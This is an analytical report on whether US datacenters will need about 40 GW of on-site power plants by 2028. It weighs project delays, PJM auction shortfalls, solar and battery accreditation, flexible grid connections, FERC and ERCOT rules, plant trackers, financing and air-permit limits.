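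### Did half of 2026's datacenters slip?

The research firm Sightline Climate (2026) found that 30 to 50% of the datacenter capacity due worldwide in 2026 was unlikely to open that year. Of at least 16 GW due, about 5 GW was under construction and the other 11 GW had only been announced. This finding led many news outlets to report in the spring of 2026 that half of the US datacenters planned for that year would be late or cancelled.

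Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the popular version of the finding to a Bloomberg article of April 1, which used Sightline's US figures of about 12 GW due in 2026, with 5 GW under construction. Within days other outlets were reporting the likely delays as cancellations. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) also repeated a report that only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction.

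Sightline's own view was much less gloomy. A Sightline analyst said in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) that 2026 was on track to beat the record set in 2025, when nearly 6 GW opened. If 30 to 50% of the 16 GW slipped, 8 to 11 GW would still open, at least a third more than the year before. Delays are also normal. Latitude Media (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, with some moving into 2026.

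Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline undercounts construction and includes too many doubtful announcements. They count, from satellite images, more than 5 GW under construction in the two largest hyperscalers' own buildings alone. Sightline's database covers datacenters larger than 50 MW announced since 2024. If hyperscalers take about five years to develop a site, many of the buildings opening in 2026 could have started too early to be included.

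Knuhtsen and colleagues also criticize forecasters who assume a project's full announced capacity is due in its first year. Some public estimates have all 1.2 GW of a campus in San Marcos, Texas, opening in 2026, although its developer, Cloudburst, had promised only 50 MW for that year. The researchers expect even the 50 MW to be late, but counting the full 1.2 GW as delayed would overstate that delay by a factor of 24.

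This is a good argument against the claim about half of 2026's datacenters, but it is weaker evidence for SemiAnalysis's own total. The firm's forecast for 2026 barely changed in six months, which is also weaker evidence for that total. Its better evidence is that it warned clients about delays at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, before the campus's tenant, the cloud company CoreWeave, next reported earnings. SemiAnalysis also says it "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. In June, however, with half the year left, that prediction could only match CoreWeave's own guidance.

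SynMax's lower estimate for 2026, 14 to 16 GW, matters more, because a lasting shortfall would greatly shrink the market for on-site power. The estimate is 24 to 33% below SemiAnalysis's 21 GW. If additions stayed that far below SemiAnalysis's path, the US would add 62 to 71 GW by the end of 2028 instead of 93 GW. New grid supply of 15 to 20 GW a year would cover 45 to 60 GW of that, leaving 2 to 26 GW for behind-the-meter plants. The 40 GW forecast would then be too high, even with very large datacenter growth.

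SemiAnalysis argues that delays mostly affect speculative projects that it never expected to open on time. That was a reasonable description in June but may be getting less accurate. In late September, Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment were threatening even prominent projects backed by big technology companies.

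### Forecasts keep rising

Forecasts of a slowdown have had a poor record so far. In March, Fortune (2026) reported a Wood Mackenzie forecast that growth in the largest developers' capital spending would slow that year, partly because Google and Meta had chosen the grid over their own power plants. By September, both companies had signed for hundreds of megawatts of on-site generation.

Another sign of a slowdown, a drop in newly announced projects, now looks weaker than it first did. Wood Mackenzie reported in March that developers had announced about 25 GW of new projects in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. Its next report put the first quarter of 2026 at 36 GW, down 19% from the previous quarter, which implies that the figure for late 2025 had been revised up to about 44 GW.

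Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026) cites a similar warning from the property company CBRE. CBRE found that capacity under construction in major markets fell nearly 6% over the year to late 2025, although supply there grew 36% and only 1.4% of space was vacant. S&P Global's *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026) estimates that about two-thirds of newly planned capacity is outside the traditional hubs, so the decline could simply mean that developers went elsewhere to find power.

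Forecasters have repeatedly raised their numbers. In late 2025, the consultancy Grid Strategies thought utilities were probably exaggerating when they forecast 90 GW of additional datacenter load by 2030, and suggested about 65 GW, according to Utility Dive. By June 2026, S&P expected 89 GW of growth, counting only from March 2026. An S&P analyst said utilities' expectations had risen by about 30% a quarter since early 2024, a rate that nearly triples a forecast in a year.

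Between December 2025 and July 2026, BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2030 by 52% and its forecast for 2035 by 83%. Another 52% increase would bring its 2030 figure to about 179 GW, or 131 GW of additions since 2025. BloombergNEF's forecast would need two such increases to come close to SemiAnalysis's 236 GW.

BloombergNEF could raise its forecast again, given how wrong the low forecasts have been. But the biggest reason for its last revision was another 101 GW of announced projects, and a project announced in 2026 adds much more to a forecast for 2030 than to one for 2028. Unless developers build much faster than BloombergNEF's averages, most of the projects behind the next revision will open too late to count towards SemiAnalysis's 40 GW.

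## How much new demand the grid can take

SemiAnalysis's forecast depends on the claim that the US grid is nearly full and that utilities can't expand it quickly. Official figures mostly support this for datacenters that want full power year-round, although batteries may add more capacity by 2028 than SemiAnalysis expects. The claim is much weaker for datacenters that would accept less power on days when the grid is most strained. Researchers at Duke University found that the existing grid could take 76 GW of such demand, nearly twice SemiAnalysis's 40 GW. Whether datacenters can connect on those terms depends largely on rules that regulators and grid operators spent much of 2026 rewriting.

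### Why little new gas power arrives before 2028

Building a gas plant used to take about 24 months. Turbines, and the transformers that connect generators to the grid, now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues therefore estimate that the whole project takes at least four years, and four to six years in some regions for the combined-cycle plants that utilities favour. A utility that ordered one in 2024 in response to the AI boom would expect it to open between 2028 and 2030. These delays are the main reason they forecast less than 10 GW of new gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027.

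Developers also cancel many planned plants after the grid operator has approved them. In PJM, about 57 GW of projects have passed their grid studies and have either signed connection agreements or can now sign them. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas, largely because they couldn't get permits, equipment or financing.

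Datacenter developers are rushing to build behind the meter partly because grid supply is slow to grow. They make the shortage worse by buying up engines and fuel cells, the machines that a utility could install fastest.

### Why each new solar farm or battery counts for less

Solar farms and batteries are quicker to build, but each one's accredited capacity falls as more of them join the grid. The table shows why for an invented region where demand peaks at 100 GW on a summer afternoon. Each 10 GW of solar produces 8 GW at 3 pm, 5 GW at 5 pm, 1 GW at 7 pm and nothing at 9 pm. The hourly columns give the demand left for other plants to meet, in GW.

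| Solar installed | 3 pm | 5 pm | 7 pm | 9 pm | Highest hour | Saved by the latest 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 92 | 85 | 100 | – |
| 10 GW | 92 | 93 | 91 | 85 | 93 | 7 GW |
| 20 GW | 84 | 88 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 3 GW |
| 30 GW | 76 | 83 | 89 | 85 | 89 | 1 GW |

The first 10 GW of solar panels replaces 7 GW of other plants, so its rating would be 70%. The third 10 GW replaces only 1 GW, because by then the hardest hour to meet demand is 7 pm, when the sun is low. Real ratings are harder to calculate, but they also fall as panels are added, for the same reason.

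Batteries have a similar problem with duration. Suppose demand is 100 GW for four hours in the evening, 95 GW for the two hours before and the two hours after, and much lower the rest of the day. The first 5 GW of four-hour batteries stores 20 GWh, just enough to lower the four-hour peak to 95 GW, so it gets full credit. That leaves eight hours at 95 GW. A second 5 GW also stores 20 GWh, but has to spread it over all eight hours, so it lowers the peak by only 2.5 GW and gets half credit.

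Jigar Shah, the clean-energy investor who doubts that off-grid datacenters work, told Latitude Media that falling ratings are a sign of success, since batteries have removed the shorter shortages. Owners can run a four-hour battery at half power for eight hours, or buy eight-hour batteries as prices fall. Buying longer batteries restores the lost credit, but running at half power doesn't, because the second batch in the example already gets its 50% that way. Shah says battery costs fell by 27% last year while the cost of gas plants rose by about as much.

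PJM's ratings show how quickly this is happening. The table combines its *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction* with its *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*. PJM's delivery years start in June, and its figures beyond 2029/30 are only indicative.

| Type of plant | 2025/26 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | 2031/32 | 2042/43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar that tracks the sun | 14% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
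| Four-hour battery | 59% | 59% | 57% | 34% | 19% |
| Eight-hour battery | 68% | 71% | 69% | 50% | 37% |
| Gas turbine without backup fuel | 62% | 67% | 59% | 56% | 71% |

Solar has already lost most of its value to PJM, largely because the coldest winter hours often come before sunrise or after sunset. In a 2025 analysis, PJM expected winter to account for about 85% of its risk of shortages in 2027 and nearly all of it by 2031.

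PJM still gives a four-hour battery nearly as much accredited capacity as a plain gas turbine. It expects the battery's rating to fall steeply, but only from June 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that an extra four-hour battery already adds little accredited capacity on most grids, which may be true where batteries are common but isn't true in PJM. A 2028 forecast that assumes batteries add almost no capacity in PJM would be too pessimistic about the grid.

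### Is the grid gaining 15 GW a year or 35 GW?

On the Latitude Media podcast, Shayle Kann guessed 35 GW a year, more than twice SemiAnalysis's 15 GW. His figure was made up of 10 to 15 GW of gas and about 20 GW of solar and batteries after accreditation.

Federal data on planned plants offer a rough check. Early in 2026, the US Energy Information Administration reported that developers planned to add a record 86 GW of large-scale capacity that year. The table applies PJM's 2029/30 ratings to those plans. The range for gas runs from the rating for turbines without backup fuel to the rating for combined-cycle plants.

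| Type of plant | Planned for 2026 | PJM rating | Accredited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43 GW | 7% | 3 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | 57% | 14 GW |
| Wind | 12 GW | 37% | 4 GW |
| Gas | 6 GW | 59–75% | 4–5 GW |
| Total | 86 GW | | About 25 GW |

The true figure is probably lower. Some of these plants will open late, some of the batteries last less than four hours, and SemiAnalysis also subtracts retiring plants to get its 15 GW. PJM's ratings are only a proxy for those in the rest of the country. ERCOT's planners, for example, give new solar no credit when they study some congested areas.

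Even so, the check suggests that Kann was close on solar and batteries, which come to 17 GW here, but much too high on gas, which SemiAnalysis got right. SemiAnalysis's total looks a little low for the next few years and more realistic for the early 2030s, when PJM expects battery ratings to be lower. Under PJM's indicative ratings for 2031/32, the same plants would count for only about 20 GW.

The earlier reconstruction gave 46 GW of behind-the-meter load by the end of 2028 if the grid gained 15 GW a year, and 36 GW if it gained 20 GW a year. Each additional 5 GW a year lowers the total by about 10 GW, so if the grid gained 25 GW a year, behind-the-meter load would be about 26 GW, well below the forecast of 40 GW.

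That assumes the grid can deliver the power, which Kann doubts. He thinks transmission and distribution are the tighter limit, since a utility with plenty of generation may still need to upgrade a substation and wait three years for a high-voltage transformer. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of datacenters in a year, which is consistent with his view. If Kann is right about both generation and transmission and distribution, his higher supply figure does little to weaken SemiAnalysis's conclusion, because a datacenter that can't get a substation still needs its own power plant, even if the utility has enough generation.

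New power lines won't help much by 2028. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect a large transmission buildout in the 2030s, once the biggest customers have good enough credit to pay for whole projects.

### PJM's two missed auctions

PJM buys most of its capacity in annual auctions. To set the amount, it adds a 20% reserve to forecast peak demand, then converts the result from installed to accredited capacity. For the year starting June 2027, the forecast peak was 164,579 MW, so PJM needed about 197,500 MW of installed capacity. It counted on roughly 77% of that, which made the requirement 152,400 MW of accredited capacity.

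PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) and PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) give the results of the last two auctions.

| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Auction results published | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Accredited capacity required | 152,400 MW | 156,013 MW |
| Bought in the auction | 134,478 MW | 138,318 MW |
| Committed by utilities that supply themselves | 11,299 MW | 10,864 MW |
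| Shortfall | 6,623 MW | 6,831 MW |
| New plants and upgrades bought | 774 MW | 525 MW |
| Reserve margin in the auction (target 20%) | 14.4% | 14.4% |

For 2027/28, PJM often quotes a shortfall of about 6,517 MW, after subtracting 106.5 MW for customers who will cut their demand when prices are high. The auction for that period was the first to fall short since PJM created these auctions in 2007.

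Most of this shortfall comes from datacenters. PJM raised its demand forecast for 2027/28 by 5,250 MW, largely because of new large customers. Without that increase, the auction would have come within about 1,800 MW of its requirement. The shortage therefore depends partly on forecast demand, and it will shrink if those datacenters open late.

PJM secured about 3,400 MW more in the July auction than before, but only 525 MW came from new plants and upgrades. PJM attributes the rise mainly to higher accreditation and to owners offering more of their existing capacity. About two-thirds of the rise in PJM's requirement came from a change in its conversion factor rather than from higher demand. Forecast peak demand still rose by 1,375 MW, well over twice the accredited capacity of the new plants and upgrades.

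The way PJM ran the auctions may make the response from developers look weaker than it is. PJM capped the price, and both auctions hit the cap, so a shortage couldn't push the price higher. PJM also held the auctions only 18 and 23 months before the capacity was due, when the normal gap is more than three years, so nobody who saw those prices could have built a gas plant in time.

A shortfall of this size means thinner reserves rather than blackouts, but the risk of blackouts grows if datacenter demand keeps rising. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, customers lose power on more than 13 days a year, compared with PJM's standard of one day in ten years.

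### How full the other regions are

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, published its latest ten-year assessment in January 2026. According to Henry, in *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, NERC found a risk of inadequate supply in 13 of 23 areas. POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* reports that NERC expects summer peak demand to rise by 224 GW over the decade, compared with the 132 GW rise it forecast in the previous edition.

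That growth covers all customers over ten years, yet it is less than SemiAnalysis expects from US datacenters alone in five years. If NERC is right about supply, many regions would run short of power even with far fewer datacenters than SemiAnalysis forecasts.

The consultancy Grid Strategies thinks NERC is too pessimistic. Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue in *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that the risk is smaller once you count plants that are likely to connect and power that regions can import from their neighbours. They also think load forecasts can overestimate demand. In an earlier paper, *A preliminary review of seasonal capacity supply*, Brooks (2026) found that NERC seemed to assume less new generation than other forecasters do.

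The timing of expected shortages also varies widely by region. NERC identified no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, although analysts quoted in Larson's *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (2026) called this a reprieve. Walton's *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* (2026) reports that the state's grid operator expects a shortfall to begin in 2033, at only about 225 MW. The outlook has improved at MISO, which runs the grid from Minnesota to Louisiana. Utility Dive's *Reliability* attributes this to forecast additions of generation outpacing growth in demand.

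The Texas figures are harder to interpret. The consultancy Ascend Analytics found that more than 80% of the large customers seeking a connection there won't have matching generation by 2030, according to *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026). But SemiAnalysis dismisses about 76% of the demand in the Texas queue as phantom, so most of those customers may never need any generation.

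A developer who can build anywhere could therefore still find grid power in some regions in 2028. SemiAnalysis calculates headroom region by region, but its national total can hide the differences between regions, because spare capacity in Minnesota doesn't help a datacenter planned for Virginia unless the developer is willing to move it.

### The case for flexible datacenters

Utilities build for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, so much of their equipment is partly idle the rest of the time. Tim Hade of Voltus, the other sceptic from the Latitude Media podcast, says the US grid runs at 30 to 40% of its capacity on average. A datacenter can use this idle capacity without adding to the peak if it cuts its consumption whenever the grid is near its limit.

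In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University estimated how much demand could fit this way. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that together account for about 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant new load to each region. In any hour when the total would exceed the region's highest summer or winter peak, they cut the new load until it fit. They increased the new load until these cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it could have used in a year.

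| Share of the new load's energy lost | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The cuts are usually partial. At the 0.25% level, a 1,000 MW datacenter would give up 21,900 MWh a year. Over 85 hours, that averages about 260 MW, or a quarter of its load. The operator could slow or move some of its computing, run backup generators or discharge batteries.

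Losing 0.25% of its output would cost a cloud company that rents out 1 GW of chips $25 million to $30 million a year. At SemiAnalysis's maximum of $100 billion in revenue per GW, the loss would be $250 million. Both amounts are far less than the cost of waiting a year for power.

But 76 GW is an upper estimate of what the grid could take on these terms. Norris and colleagues didn't model transmission limits within each region, breakdowns at power plants or how quickly plants can change their output. They assumed that a region can meet any peak it has met before. Adding 76 GW of near-constant demand would keep the grid close to its peak for many more hours. Plant owners would have less time for maintenance in spring and autumn, and a breakdown in those near-peak hours would be more dangerous. Growth in other customers' demand since 2024 has also used some of the spare capacity.

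The 76 GW is also available only once. On the path reconstructed earlier, SemiAnalysis expects about 93 GW of new datacenters from 2026 to 2028. Flexible connections for 76 GW, plus 45 to 60 GW of new grid supply, would cover all of them. By 2030, the total added since the start of 2026 reaches 236 GW. The same 76 GW plus five years of new grid supply would leave 60 to 85 GW of that without grid power. Flexibility could therefore remove the shortage behind the 2028 forecast, but it would only delay the need for many more power plants.

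Hade considers this the critical flaw in SemiAnalysis's method. "You can't draw a conclusion without thinking about flexibility," he told Latitude Media. He also cites Amit Narayan's much larger estimate of spare capacity, 300 GW. Narayan's company, GridCare, looks for room on the grid for datacenters.

Hade is right that subtracting supply from demand doesn't show that datacenters will build power plants to fill the gap. However, he seems to have misread the demand forecast he accepted from SemiAnalysis, taking it to be 80 GW of new datacenters over five years. SemiAnalysis almost certainly means 84 GW in 2030 alone. Ordinary grid supply and a little flexibility would be plenty for Hade's 80 GW, but not for SemiAnalysis's 236 GW.

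### Why few datacenters are flexible yet

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues accept that the grid has physical room for new demand, but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow the use of that room. They also note PJM's view that flexibility can help only if PJM can call on it through its normal market, rather than by asking customers manually in an emergency.

Hade, whose company sells flexibility, admits that flexibility is "exceptionally hard" but thinks it needs only new market rules and better software, and that the industry could have both within one to two years. Building dozens of off-grid campuses would take far more electricians than the US has.

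Eliahou Ontiveros says Google has made fairly large flexibility deals with utilities. Meta improvised a flexible connection near Columbus, Ohio, because it didn't want to wait for a new substation. It connected a datacenter to the two existing substations on either side, which let it add computers without adding grid capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros expects Meta to have to cut that datacenter's load on peak summer days until its on-site gas plant is ready.

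Regulators are also starting to write flexible service into formal rules. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, FERC has approved a "non-firm" transmission service for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central US. The grid operator can interrupt this service when lines are full.

These examples show that flexible connections are possible, but they total far less than tens of gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's caution looks justified so far, though the firm has published no estimate of how many gigawatts the obstacles will hold back.

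### Federal and PJM rules

In late 2025, at the direction of the Department of Energy, FERC began work on a rule to speed up grid connections for customers larger than 20 MW. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC's June 2026 orders to the six grid operators stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but left the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

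The operators filed their answers on November 16. PJM proposed to study new datacenters and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on load flexibility, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and making costs clearer. A joint study makes sense because a datacenter and a power plant in the same area may need fewer new lines together than separately. But any datacenter that waits for PJM's new process would get its answer in late 2027 at the earliest, and would still need its equipment after that.

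PJM had already tried to make datacenters more flexible with a plan that would have offered an interim service and allowed it to cut power to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

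The decision could increase or decrease the use of behind-the-meter power. Datacenters in PJM have one less reason to bring their own generation, since PJM can't single them out for cuts. But they also can't connect early in exchange for accepting cuts, which may leave an on-site plant as the only quick option. The dispute over state authority will be hard to avoid, because datacenters that buy from a utility are retail customers.

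Datacenters beside power plants have clearer rules. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create new transmission services for them, including the option, described earlier, to pay for only part of a full connection. A developer that pairs a datacenter with a new plant can now choose a small grid connection instead of staying off the grid entirely.

PJM is also trying to add supply. On June 12, 2026, FERC accepted an Expedited Interconnection Track, which shortens the grid study for selected new generators to about 10 months. That helps batteries more than gas plants, because a gas developer that finishes the study in 2027 still waits three to four years for a turbine unless it has already ordered one.

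PJM's other remedy is a backstop auction, which would offer new plants 15-year contracts. Its existing rules call for one only after three auctions in a row fall well short. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM filed its plan in August, after two shortfalls, and said datacenter demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038. Long contracts should help developers who can't get financing, but they can't get a new gas plant built by 2028 either.

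### Texas and the hybrid site

FERC's orders don't cover ERCOT, which wrote its own rules. Under its Batch Zero process, ERCOT studies large customers in groups instead of one at a time. It gives each site a withdrawal limit, which is the most power the site may ever draw from the grid, regardless of how much generation it has. ERCOT's board approved the framework on June 1, 2026, and it took effect on July 11.

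A site that builds its own power plant can connect more computers than the local lines could supply, as long as its draw from the grid stays within its limit. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW datacenter that may draw only 100 MW from the grid. The table follows such a site, assuming it eventually has 1,000 MW of gas engines.

| Situation | On-site output | Grid | Datacenter load |
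|---|---|---|---|
| First day, no engines ready | 0 MW | Supplies 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 400 MW of engines ready | 400 MW | Supplies 100 MW | 500 MW |
| All engines ready | 900 MW | Supplies 100 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 200 MW of engines fail | 800 MW | Supplies 100 MW | 900 MW |
| Datacenter needs only 700 MW | 1,000 MW | Takes 300 MW | 700 MW |

The site can start with a tenth of its load and add more as each engine arrives. If 200 MW of engines fail, it can't draw more power from the grid, so it has to cut 100 MW of load or use batteries. The arrangement in the last row also requires permission to export power, which ERCOT studies separately.

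ERCOT stresses that this connection isn't faster, since the site still has to wait for its 100 MW. But even a connection this small lets the datacenter share the grid's frequency and inertia, which avoids many of the difficulties of running an isolated plant. If all 40 GW in SemiAnalysis's forecast were connected on these terms, the grid would have to supply only 4 GW.

Such sites would also narrow the disagreement with Hade. He expects datacenters with both their own generation and a grid connection to become common, and objects mainly to those with no grid connection. SemiAnalysis would count many of the hybrid sites as behind-the-meter.

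Batch Zero also created an option that could reduce the need for on-site plants. A datacenter with no generation can connect at its full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its power use when transmission lines are congested, for example from 150 to 100 MW. ERCOT relaxes the restriction as new lines are built, and sets a date for ending it. For a company that can slow its computing for a few hours, waiting for full grid power this way is much cheaper than building a gas plant.

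## How many planned power plants are being built

Even with a shortage of grid power, private power plants will reach 40 GW only if developers can finish them. Developers have announced well over twice that much capacity, but less than 5 GW was running in the autumn of 2026. Most of the rest still lacked something essential, such as a paying tenant, an air permit or a gas supply.

### Orders, announcements and construction

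SemiAnalysis counts equipment orders, and in September Holbrook and colleagues reported 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter AI datacenters, including about 20 GW placed between April and June. They exclude announcements without orders, so their count is better evidence of serious projects than press releases are. But buyers may not have permits or a gas supply yet, and some of the equipment may be going to sites outside the US.

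Cleanview counts planned plants even if no one has ordered their generating equipment. In June, Thomas sorted the 59 projects in Cleanview's survey by how far along each was.

| Status in June 2026 | Projects | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

Three-quarters of the operating capacity belonged to xAI. Cleanview's total reached 97 GW in August, according to The Star's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives the most recent figures: more than 115 GW planned, 15.8 GW under construction and 4.9 GW operating.

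Two other organisations keep similar lists. The research group Global Energy Monitor counted 189 GW of gas plants in development for US datacenters in August, nearly twice as much as six months earlier (Martos, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). BloombergNEF's March count covered the whole world, though almost 90% of the projects were in the US (Bloomberg Law, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026). By August, BloombergNEF was tracking 126 GW at 99 proposed US plants. Day and Chediak (2026) warn in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* that the list includes some phantom projects and long shots.

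| Count | What it covers | Total | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March | On-site gas plants worldwide | 114 GW | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Cleanview, June | Behind-the-meter plants at US datacenters | 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, August | US gas plants meant to power datacenters directly | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | Not included |
| BloombergNEF, August | On-site gas plants in the US | 126 GW | Not given | Not given |
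| SemiAnalysis, September | Binding equipment orders | 75 GW | Not given | Not given |
| Cleanview, autumn | Behind-the-meter gas plants at US datacenters | 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |

### Why the construction figures differ

The figures for capacity under construction range from 1.1 to 16.9 GW, partly because trackers disagree about what has to be under construction for a plant to count. Cleanview's June report gives two figures. Crews were building 1.1 GW of power plants, while 7.8 GW of generators were planned at datacenters where work of any kind was under way and power was due in 2027. The larger figure includes 2.58 GW at OpenAI's Shackelford campus, where satellite images showed no generators, and 2.45 GW at Project Jupiter, where buildings hadn't begun to go up by April.

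Large plants also open in stages. Once work starts on the first 200 MW of a 2 GW plant, a tracker can count the whole plant as under construction or only the 200 MW. Cleanview switched methods in October, when Thomas announced a tracker that gives each generating unit its own status.

That switch makes the growth since June hard to measure. Thomas wrote in October that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the June report and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Those rates would bring the June figures to a little under 4 GW operating and about 4.4 GW under construction, but Newsroom America reports 15.8 GW under construction. The most likely explanation is that Cleanview recalculated its June figures with the new method before comparing them. If so, capacity under construction grew about fourfold in four months, and the apparent fourteenfold jump from 1.1 to 15.8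 GW is mostly due to the change in method.

Global Energy Monitor's 16.9 GW makes the higher figure more believable, though its category of plants that power datacenters "directly" may include some that deliver power over the grid. Cleanview also keeps finding plants it had missed. One of the largest plants in operation, at Novva's datacenter in West Jordan, Utah, opened with almost no media attention.

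The trackers agree more closely on what is already running. SemiAnalysis expects 3 GW of IT capacity by the end of 2026, which requires 4.6 to 4.9 GW of generators with the earlier allowances for cooling and spare machines. Cleanview counts about the same amount.

The two counts of orders for Bloom's fuel cells are also close, at 3.8 GW from Holbrook and colleagues and 3.9 GW from Thomas. For turbines and engines, however, SemiAnalysis counts about 71 GW of orders, while Cleanview could match only about 23 GW to a named manufacturer in its June report. Three more months of orders account for some of the difference. Much of the rest may be machines that buyers have ordered but not yet named in a permit application, which would mean those projects are at an early stage.

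### Finding a tenant and a lender

Developers work on several stages of a project at once, so the times in this table overlap.

| Stage | What the project needs | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | A tenant whose contract satisfies lenders | Varies; can stop a project indefinitely |
| Air permit | Approval from a state or local regulator | About a month for the simplest Texas permit, often a year or more elsewhere |
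| Gas | A pipeline and a guaranteed supply | 19 months for a 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana |
| Equipment | Generators, transformers and switchgear | 15–24 months for engines; after 2030 for new turbine orders |
| Construction | Electricians and other skilled workers | Weeks to 10 months to install the generators |

Finance is often the hardest stage for a new developer. An off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per GW of IT capacity, and manufacturers want deposits long before the plant earns anything. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem in which lenders want a long contract with a reliable tenant before they commit, while tenants want a credible design and opening date before they sign. The developer can't offer a credible date until it has paid for a place in the equipment queue, and it needs a loan to do that.

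xAI avoided the problem by building its own plant, probably with its shareholders' money. Some developers with experience in both energy and construction include the power plant in the price of the datacenter, which then often exceeds $20 million per MW. Others bring in a specialist such as VoltaGrid, which owns the generators and sells the power under a long contract.

Fermi America planned up to 17 GW of generation at Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas. Its website described the project as under construction, but in June Cleanview reported that satellite images had shown no noticeable work there for months. Fermi had bought more than 600 MW of used and surplus gas turbines, but it couldn't raise the money to build because it hadn't signed a tenant.

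Other developers besides Fermi could also receive generators before they have customers. Thomas reported in June that the Joule campus in Utah would have 455 MW of engines by late 2026, but that it would have no buildings until 2027 and had no tenant. Homer City, a 4.5 GW project in Pennsylvania, was expecting its first turbines that month and had no main tenant either.

### The 250-ton line

A gas plant needs an air permit, and how hard it is to get one depends on the plant's "potential to emit", the weight of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full capacity for a year. For gas generators, the pollutants that matter most are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog.

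Under federal rules, a plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant counts as a major source. Its owner has to use the best available pollution controls, model the effect on local air and usually supply a year of air monitoring data. The public gets at least 30 days to comment. Plants below that limit need only a simpler construction permit from the state or county.

Even a clean gas plant reaches this limit quickly. Holbrook and colleagues take a 250 MW plant that emits 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, which assumes good pollution controls:

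- 250 MW running for 8,760 hours produces 2.19 billion kilowatt-hours.
- At 0.10 grams each, that is 219 million grams of NOx, or 219 metric tons.
- A metric ton is about 1.1 US tons, so the plant emits about 241 US tons a year.

The same plant would reach 250 tons at about 259 MW. A 1,200 MW plant, the size in the running example, would emit about 1,160 tons.

The limit is lower where the air already violates federal standards. For cities with too much ozone, the table shows the largest plant that would stay within the limit at the same emission rate.

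| Location | NOx limit for a major source | Largest plant within it |
|---|---|---|
| Areas that meet the standards | 250 tons a year | 259 MW |
| Northern Virginia, Phoenix | 100 tons | 104 MW |
| Chicago, Salt Lake City, Las Vegas | 50 tons | 52 MW |
| Dallas, Houston | 25 tons | 26 MW |

In these cities, a major source also has to pay to cut 1.1 to 1.5 tons of pollution elsewhere in the area for every ton it adds. Combined-cycle plants face a 100-ton limit even where the air is clean, because the Environmental Protection Agency classes them with steam plants. This gives developers another reason to choose simpler, less efficient turbines.

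Developers have several ways to keep a plant's emissions below the 250-ton threshold. They can accept a legal cap on running hours or fuel, though a very low cap won't work for a plant that needs to run all year. They can divide a campus into separate plants, but the regulator may count them as one. They can also use fuel cells, which emit so little NOx that a very large plant can stay below the threshold.

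A developer can also choose which state to build in. xAI put the computers of Colossus 2 in Tennessee and the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, where it could run trailer-mounted turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in court. Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026.

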